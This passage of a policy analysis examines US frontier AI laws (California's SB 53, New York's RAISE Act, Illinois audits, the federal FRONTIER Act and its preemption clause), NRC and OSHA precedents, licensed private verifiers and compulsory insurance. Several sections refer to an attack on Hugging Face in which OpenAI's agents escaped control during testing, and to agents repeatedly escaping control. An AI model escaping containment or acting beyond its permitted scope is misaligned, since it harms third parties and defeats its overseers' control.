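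The audit does not cover whether the framework is good enough. The law requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. An auditor can check that the review took place but does not have to agree with its conclusion. The audit report's recommendations cover how to comply better, not where to set the danger threshold. A developer whose framework promised only a multiple-choice virology test could pass the audit by running that test.

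The state also sees less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The law exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

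The New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would close some of these gaps. The verifier would also report where a framework was too vague for anyone to judge compliance, and whether the developer's redactions were justified. The state could inspect the full report, and the verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The verifier would still not judge whether a clear framework was safe. California has taken a different route with SB 813, its law on private verifiers.

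### How much the frameworks promise

An audit of compliance is more useful when the framework contains firm commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the passages they relied on, their reasoning and how the company could improve.

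Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, which the authors call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
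| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" in their thresholds without explaining how to measure them. Most frameworks also included phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in passages about important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can hardly break commitments this vague, so d, the chance that a check finds a breach, falls towards zero even when an auditor or attorney general has full access to the company.

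The absolute scores deserve some caution. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also worked on the study, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with one approach to risk management. The authors judged whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work, and they acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss because at least one company has already adopted each practice in it.

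### Following a weak framework, or rewriting a strong one

A developer can comply with these laws by following a framework that demands little. ARI argues that SB 53 would let a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not consider them important. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because a company can be fined for skipping a difficult test only if it committed to running it.

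A developer can also weaken its existing framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

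This argument is serious because a pause by one company does little good if another builds the same model a few months later with fewer precautions. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them has to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

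SB 53 would allow the same change in a framework it covers. After a material modification, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change or judge the justification. The text also does not specify which version binds the developer before it publishes the new one, so a company might release a model under weaker rules and announce them a few weeks later.

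The duty to justify changes still has some value, because a published reason gives customers, journalists and legislators something to dispute. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear explanation, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible update or a retreat. A state could go further by requiring developers to announce a weaker commitment before acting on it, or to finish evaluating a model under the framework that applied when its training began.

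### Evidence first, or minimum standards

The Carnegie report supports the design because it gathers evidence before legislators settle on firmer rules. The design's principle, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53 passed. Ziosi and colleagues expect that California's early choices, such as how much detail it demands in frameworks and how it sorts incident reports, will shape how it manages these risks for years.

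They do not consider the law sufficient, and say California must build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The second seems especially urgent. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed. If the definition excludes events like the Hugging Face attack, that report could be nearly empty after a year in which agents repeatedly escaped control, and legislators would learn little from it.

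Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it and also co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic. Another of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These job changes don't refute the report's argument, but they show how easily people can move between designing the checks, carrying them out and working for the companies being checked.

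ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but wants far more from a federal law. It objects most strongly that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. ARI would give a federal agency power to set minimum standards, check compliance, change which companies the law covers, and act in an emergency. OpenAI moved some way in this direction after the Hugging Face attack, when it said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

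The main objection to minimum standards is that officials may choose the wrong ones and then be slow to correct them. That is a better reason to keep a detailed list of tests out of a statute than to have no minimum at all. A regulator could follow ARI's proposal to draw standards from companies' own commitments, starting with practices that at least one developer has already adopted, and could revise the standards every year. Judging by the peer ceiling of 54%, such a minimum could be about three times as demanding as the typical framework, though a practice that suits one company may not suit all twelve.

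New York could test part of this idea without a new law. Its office can add reporting and publication requirements and require developers to send it their frameworks. It could therefore ask each developer to explain why it had not adopted a safeguard that a competitor uses. The act does not clearly let the office reject the explanation.

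## Federal oversight of state AI regimes in the United States

Congress can preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Stricter state laws would survive if Congress set minimum requirements, but not if it set maximum ones.

### From the Senate vote to the executive order

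In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that included them.

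President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, the privacy advocate, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order can't eliminate a state law by itself, because the administration still has to persuade a judge that the particular law is invalid.

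The federal effort against state AI laws has had some success without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits brought against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws despite the executive order.

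### The draft with a three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written two proposals for federal rules. The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on 4 June 2026. It would have made large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). For three years, it would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

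*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the freeze. Brad Carson, the head of ARI, said the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against other state measures too.

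Obernolte and Trahan introduced their second proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would restrict states on fewer subjects than their June draft, and the restrictions would have no expiry date. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but that provision comes from the June draft.

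### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Each higher tier also has the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
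| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a federally licensed verifier assess whether its precautions are adequate |

Counting spending extends the requirements to laboratories that the state laws largely miss. A company that had spent $2 billion on development and earned $60 million in revenue over three years would need a framework and an audit, although the states' revenue threshold is $500 million a year. A laboratory with no revenue would still need neither.

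A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. This goes further than SB 53, which leaves most of the content to developers. Like the audit in Illinois, the annual audit would examine whether a developer follows its framework. For very large developers, the verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce the verifier's findings, which amounts to a back-check.

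Under the verifier's cost-benefit test, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model would bring society $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. But two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 3%, and at 3% the expected damage is $300 billion, so the model fails.

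The federal bill would require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Developers would therefore probably have to report a case like the Hugging Face attack, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

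The maximum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that skips a test to release a model a week early and earn an extra $2 million could owe up to $7 million if the violation lasts all week. A fine of that size would deter the developer if the government had more than about a 29% chance of detecting and proving the violation. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days in most cases. Each renewal could last up to 90 days and would require a new finding.

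ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations. The bill also contradicts itself on redactions. One clause gives the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publication, but another provides only a redacted copy of the annual audit. The bill funds the new office only through registration fees.

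### What Section 9(b) would stop states from doing

Section 9(b) sets a ceiling on state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' July summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets. But "new" is ambiguous. A state could argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not new, and a court would have to decide.

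The ceiling on state law also covers more developers than the federal rules do. Section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duty to report incidents applies only above 10^26 operations. If thieves copied a smaller developer's model, federal law would not require a report and states could not require one. The under secretary may raise the threshold, which would widen this gap, but may not lower it, even if better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous.

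The wording might leave room for stricter state rules of a different kind. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in New York's original RAISE bill, may not count as a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that it does, especially if the state needed outside tests to enforce it.

States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it could probably continue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended, so the federal government could protect a developer by filing a weak case and settling it.

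### The change to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Until she does, lawyers cannot tell whether a court would compare whole laws or individual provisions.

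Trahan may also have to proceed without her co-author, Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he has not signed on to the changes. Besides the floor, these include wider incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The floor largely defeats the purpose for which Obernolte's office promoted the July bill, which was to set "a uniform national standard" and prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

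Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends, so someone will have to introduce it again. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

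Rival bills would put different federal bodies in charge. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu would let the secretary of homeland security order AI systems shut down after certain catastrophes. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models. House leaders have not decided which committee would handle such bills, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

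### Who decides that a state law is more protective

A federal floor requires someone to compare state laws with the federal one. California's SB 53 shows why this may be hard. It protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not, but it allows 15 days rather than 72 hours to report most incidents and requires no outside audit. A reviewer who compared the laws as a whole might judge SB 53 weaker and strike down all of it, including the whistleblower protection, while one who compared them provision by provision would keep that protection and drop the 15-day deadline.

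If Congress doesn't say who decides whether a state law is "more protective", judges will decide, probably after a developer has refused to comply, and that could take years. Congress could instead ask a federal agency to rule on each state law in advance, but the obvious candidate is the Department of Commerce, which Trump ordered to list onerous state AI laws. An administration that disliked state regulation could rule that very few state laws are "more protective".

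Comparing texts would show only whether a state had adopted a stronger rule. Someone would also have to check whether the state enforced it. American law has addressed both questions for decades in other fields, including radioactive materials and workplace safety.

### How the NRC reviews Agreement States

Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has let states take over regulating most radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges. The federal government still regulates nuclear power plants. A state signs an agreement with what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must find that the state's programme is adequate to protect public health and compatible with the federal one. By 2019, 39 states had signed agreements, and they now oversee more than four-fifths of the country's licences for these materials.

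To test compatibility, the NRC sorts its own rules into categories instead of comparing whole laws. A state must copy some rules almost exactly, including basic radiation limits and rules that affect trade between states. For others, it must achieve the same essential objective but may be stricter. It may ignore the rest. Congress or Commerce could do the same for AI, for example by requiring every state to define an incident the same way while letting states require more audits.

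A review team visits each state roughly every four or five years. It usually includes regulators from other Agreement States as well as NRC staff. The team checks staffing and training, whether inspections happen on time, and the quality of inspections, licences and responses to incidents. Its members read case files and accompany state inspectors on visits. A board of senior NRC managers then decides whether the state's programme is adequate, adequate but in need of improvement, or inadequate.

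A weak programme faces closer monitoring, then probation, suspension and termination. The NRC put Georgia on probation in 2013, after a 2012 review, and lifted the probation once the state had improved. The NRC does not appear to have ended any state's agreement against its will. Idaho gave its programme back voluntarily in 1991.

A federal regulator can be less careful than a state one. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that its investigators had invented a company and obtained a licence for it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 28 days. They then altered the licence so that they could order far more radioactive material. When they applied in Maryland, an Agreement State, officials said they would visit the company first, and the investigators withdrew the application. In 2016, the GAO reported a later test in which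 the NRC and one state refused fake companies but another state licensed one. These attempts are too few to show which level is better on average, but they show why someone should test both.

### State plans for workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state run its own workplace-safety programme if its standards and enforcement are "at least as effective" as the federal ones. A federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), judges whether states meet this explicit minimum. There are 29 such programmes, in 27 states and two territories, and seven cover only state and local government workers. OSHA pays up to half the cost.

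OSHA first approves a state's plan provisionally and can keep enforcing its own rules alongside the state. If it later grants final approval, its inspectors generally withdraw. OSHA evaluates every plan each year and normally studies a sample of case files every second year. Anyone may complain to OSHA about how a state runs its plan.

The act generally lets a state set stricter standards than the federal ones, but a state standard for products sold across state lines must meet a compelling local need and must not unduly burden interstate commerce. An AI model is almost by definition such a product, and its catastrophic risks are rarely local. A federal minimum standard for AI with the same exception would therefore mostly prevent states from setting stricter rules.

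The worst failure came in North Carolina, where a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet killed 25 people in September 1991, many of them trapped behind locked doors. State inspectors had never visited the plant in its 11 years. The state had far fewer inspectors than federal benchmarks called for, and annual federal monitoring had not corrected this. OSHA then took back part of the enforcement for several years, until the state had hired more inspectors. It could act quickly because North Carolina's plan did not yet have final approval.

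In 2022, OSHA proposed to revoke its final approval of Arizona's plan because the state had been slow to adopt several federal rules. Arizona then adopted them, and OSHA dropped the proposal in 2023. As with the NRC, no state appears to have lost its whole programme involuntarily. One reason is probably cost, since OSHA would have to replace hundreds of state inspectors with its own.

| | Radioactive materials (NRC) | Workplace safety (OSHA) |
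|---|---|---|
| Test for the state | Adequate and compatible | At least as effective |
| Programmes | 39 by 2019 | 29 |
| Regular review | Every four or five years | Every year |
| Case of failure | Georgia, on probation in 2013 | North Carolina, 1991 |
| Whole programme ended involuntarily | Apparently never | Apparently never |

Even the "at least as effective" requirement proved hard to assess. In 2011, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA had not determined whether state programmes improved safety as much as its own did. OSHA mostly counted activities, such as inspections. It also had not established how effective its own programme was, so it had no clear standard for the states to meet.

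Federal oversight would be easier for frontier AI in one respect, because the July bill has the federal government enforce the minimum itself. A state that neglected its stricter law would lose only the additional protection. With so few developers, Commerce could also take over a state's work without hiring hundreds of inspectors. It could check a state at fairly low cost by asking what the state had done about each incident developers reported to both governments. Both schemes suggest that Commerce would rarely use its power to displace a state, so probation and public findings would matter more.

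### What local flexibility gains

State frontier AI laws have so far mostly copied California's, although Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Utah's bill, for example, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois added an annual audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act contains a very similar one. State laws have produced very few results so far, and the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so Congress would be adopting the requirement before anyone knew whether it worked.

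A better argument is that states legislate faster than Congress. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and 15 months later Congress had not passed a comparable law. A freeze starting in mid-2026 would have lasted until mid-2029, and "three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. States are slower to apply their laws, though. Developers have no duties under New York's RAISE Act until January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

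Carson argues that states are a backstop when Congress does nothing. The strongest support for this is probably California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed four months after the Hugging Face attack. But the suit relied on general laws that even the July bill would preserve, so it does not show that the state needed a special AI law to act. SB 53 would have been more useful if the state had first learned of the attack through it. A state backstop can also fail when the White House opposes it, as happened in Utah.

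### What central rules gain

Supporters of federal rules usually argue that companies need one standard. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that some states require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out. That conflict is real, but it concerns child safety, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. A frontier developer can currently satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires.

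CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his growth assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and three similar frontier laws can account for very little of it, although the cost of frontier laws would rise if 20 states each defined an incident differently.

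Scarce expertise is a stronger reason to centralise. Few people can judge whether a test for biological weapons is any good, and 50 states cannot all hire them. New York has already turned to a university for help. Trahan's office said of the June draft that audits and whistleblower rules "can be better implemented at the federal level". But the federal government would have to hire such experts too, and the July bill gives its new office no budget to do so. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models.

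Some evidence about frontier models is also dangerous to share. A report on how a model helped plan an attack could help the next attacker. A federal office can store classified material more easily than a state emergency agency. The July bill requires the under secretary to restrict reports to staff who need them, but it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them, so its sponsors evidently thought the danger was manageable.

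The last argument is that companies will choose the laxest state, or that states will relax their rules to attract them. Congress made this argument in the 1977 law on surface coal mining, stating that national standards would keep competition between coal producers from undermining states that wanted strict rules. The federal government enforced that law against states. In 1984, it took over parts of enforcement in Tennessee and Oklahoma, and Tennessee then gave up its programme.

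Frontier developers have less to gain from moving than this argument suggests, because a state can regulate a company that does business there even if its headquarters are elsewhere. OpenAI would not escape New York's law by moving to Texas unless it also gave up its New York customers. States do compete for data centres, so they face real pressure to loosen their rules, but the texts of the three existing laws show no sign of a race to the bottom. The latest, Illinois's, is the strictest on audits. A federal ceiling carries a different risk, because weak enforcement by the Department of Commerce would affect every developer in the country.

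## Private verifiers licensed by government

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, and California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate them. Both follow an approach that goes back to a 2019 paper by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The current version is their *Regulatory Markets* (2026).

### How a regulatory market would work

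Hadfield and Clark think legislatures cannot turn their aims for AI into technical requirements fast enough. They also think that when legislatures leave this work to industry, companies end up making choices about values that voters should control.

Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, and private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it. Every company in the regulated field must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government can express an outcome as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and, if the government authorises it, fines them.

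Hadfield and Clark favor a market mainly because they expect profits to draw engineers and investment into developing new ways of supervising AI, such as software that continually samples a bank's automated decisions. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to invent such tools.

A private regulator could also work in several countries. In one example from the proposal, seven regulators check face-recognition software by different methods. One country licenses all seven, while another rejects the one that relies on panels of ordinary people. A company then picks a regulator licensed where it wants to sell. Governments would not have to agree on a common standard, which the proposed International AI Organization would require. However, no international body would check whether a government was licensing regulators carelessly.

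Their example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose work gave "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state attackers make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and could add more specific measures as they learned more.

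### How government would regulate the regulators

Companies could choose and switch regulators, so they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark try to prevent this by requiring every regulator to achieve outcomes set by the government in order to get and keep its licence. Regulators would then compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver.

The government would examine a private regulator's methods before licensing it and measure its results afterwards. It could compare accident rates among cars overseen by different regulators, audit random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or try to break into drones that a regulator had approved. It could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that did badly.

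Comparing outcomes should work best for common harms. Suppose cars under a careful regulator have 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and cars under a lax one have 130. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by about 10, so the government would have good reason to investigate. Biological attacks are too rare for the government to compare red-teaming companies by counting them. The expert group would have to judge the companies' tests directly, which takes much of the skill that the government lacked.

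Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need more technical staff, but they expect it to have less to oversee, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. For frontier AI, the task would hardly shrink, because there are about as many frontier developers as there would be regulators.

Regulators with few clients also have more reason to be lenient. If five developers were divided among three private regulators and each paid the same fee, no regulator could have more than three clients, and losing one would cost it at least a third of its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain among so few companies. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for developers to switch, but this would also make it easier to leave a strict regulator.

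Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will expose rivals that win clients by cheating. A regulator that has just lost a client has a good reason to do so, but regulators could also collude or share a blind spot. Hadfield and Clark cite two historical warnings: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing. In both cases, they say, the government had failed to invest in checking its intermediaries.

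### Protection from lawsuits for developers that opt in

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to set standards, certify developers that choose to take part, and audit those developers once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that later sponsored SB 813.

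A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would not cover claims under civil-rights or consumer-protection law, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI could still have faced tort claims over the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during its own tests. Lawmakers could also restrict the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

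Ball argues that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. He compares AI to telephone networks and electricity, whose suppliers are generally not liable for crimes that customers commit with them. He notes that by most estimates only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. But under his scheme, the victim of a cyberattack might be able to sue only the attacker, who may be impossible to find.

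Ball proposes a harsh safeguard against lax certifiers. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection. If choosing a lenient body would save a developer $10 million a year and the protection is worth $300 million, the choice pays only when the yearly chance of revocation is below one in 30.

The commission might hesitate to use this power because it would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones. The EU's nine-month grace period for clients of a dismissed certifier reduces that problem, but it also gives them less reason to choose a good certifier. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct, so a body that was only somewhat lax might keep its licence for years.

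His commission would also have less say over the standards than the government has in Hadfield and Clark's plan. It would judge whether applicants had the technical ability to do the certification they planned, but would have no broad power to make rules. Lawmakers could set numerical targets later, when they had more data. Until then, the private bodies would largely decide what level of safety is sufficient, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark want to reserve for elected governments.

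### The objection that developers choose their own referees

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that private experts may judge AI better than officials can, but he objects to letting developers choose them. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that a developer will look for a verifier likely to pass it, and that a verifier hoping for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Companies selling securities shopped among rating agencies in this way before 2008. Weil thinks a liability shield makes the problem worse, because the developer then does what earns the shield instead of what reduces risk most cheaply.

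Weil doubts that licensing can fix this. To spot a lax verifier, a public body must be able to second-guess technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government had such a body, it would need private verifiers much less.

Supporters can reply that checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. Hadfield and Clark add that having several regulators would give the government several sources of data, and that fees from developers would cover part of the cost. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that independent experts can keep pace with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Another Fathom author, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares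 verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory did what it promised.

The two Fathom arguments support outside testing but leave open who should choose the tester. A government could address that part of Weil's objection by assigning verifiers itself, as the European Commission will for some AI systems.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would replace the verifiers with insurers. Every frontier developer would have to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and make coverage conditional on fixing any problems it found. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it expected, and one that overestimated it would lose the client to a competitor. The insurer could hire independent evaluators, who would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong.

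Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers worried about electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI model, however, could attack a company that has never dealt with its developer, so customers put less pressure on AI developers to be careful.

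Insurance policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let the public download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers have little data on losses from frontier AI, but Weil notes that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents.

Ball cites a more worrying precedent from the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, struggling to afford insurance or even to find it. If that happened in AI, a duty to carry insurance would amount to a ban. Weil thinks a developer that cannot afford the premium for a risky practice should change the practice. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the developer's conduct, but an insurer that cannot assess the technology might turn away even a careful developer.

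### Losses too large to insure

An insurer pays no more than the policy's limit, so the premium reflects little of the damage a catastrophe would cause. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $10 billion and a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion. The insurer's expected payout is $50 million for the smaller loss and $10 million for the larger one, although the expected damage from the larger one is $10 billion.

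| Event | Expected damage | Expected payment by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $5 billion in damage | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in damage | $10 billion | $10 million |

The premium would be about $60 million before overheads and profit, or 0.6% of the expected damage. A precaution that halved the risk of the catastrophe would save society $5 billion on average but lower the premium by only $5 million. The developer would have little financial reason to adopt it if it cost more than $5 million.

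Weil acknowledges the problem and says that, for such events, insurers have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. The difficulty he raised about licensing then returns, because someone in government must be able to recognise a bad assessment. Setting the minimum coverage also requires some idea of how much damage a model could do.

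He suggests several ways to cover larger losses. One follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the operators of all licensed US reactors help pay for an accident at any of them. If five developers could each pay $200 billion, they would cover a tenth of the $10 trillion, and each would have a reason to care what the others were doing. The government could also share extreme costs, as it does for terrorist attacks. That would help compensate victims but would not by itself make developers more careful.

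Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. This would punish dangerous behaviour before it caused a catastrophe, but a court would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had come to happening.

Weil argues that many precautions reduce both small and large harms. Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and would also help against a far more dangerous escape. The overlap is probably smaller for biological weapons, since a filter that blocks advice on making a pathogen may prevent few of the ordinary claims that insurers pay. Insurance therefore looks promising for cyberattacks and other harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price. For the rarest disasters, a government still needs experts who can judge the tests.

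The two approaches can be combined. Weil says Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act.

### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, but in 2025 it was rewritten to regulate AI. Under the new text, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models and applications. To get a licence, an organisation would have needed a plan for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful persuasion and models that escape control. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that much of this proposal was later removed.

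The first draft of SB 813 to address AI gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Legislators then dropped the presumption. In July 2026, Weil criticised the bill's liability shield and wrote that the bill had failed, but the bill was still pending and legislators had already removed the shield.

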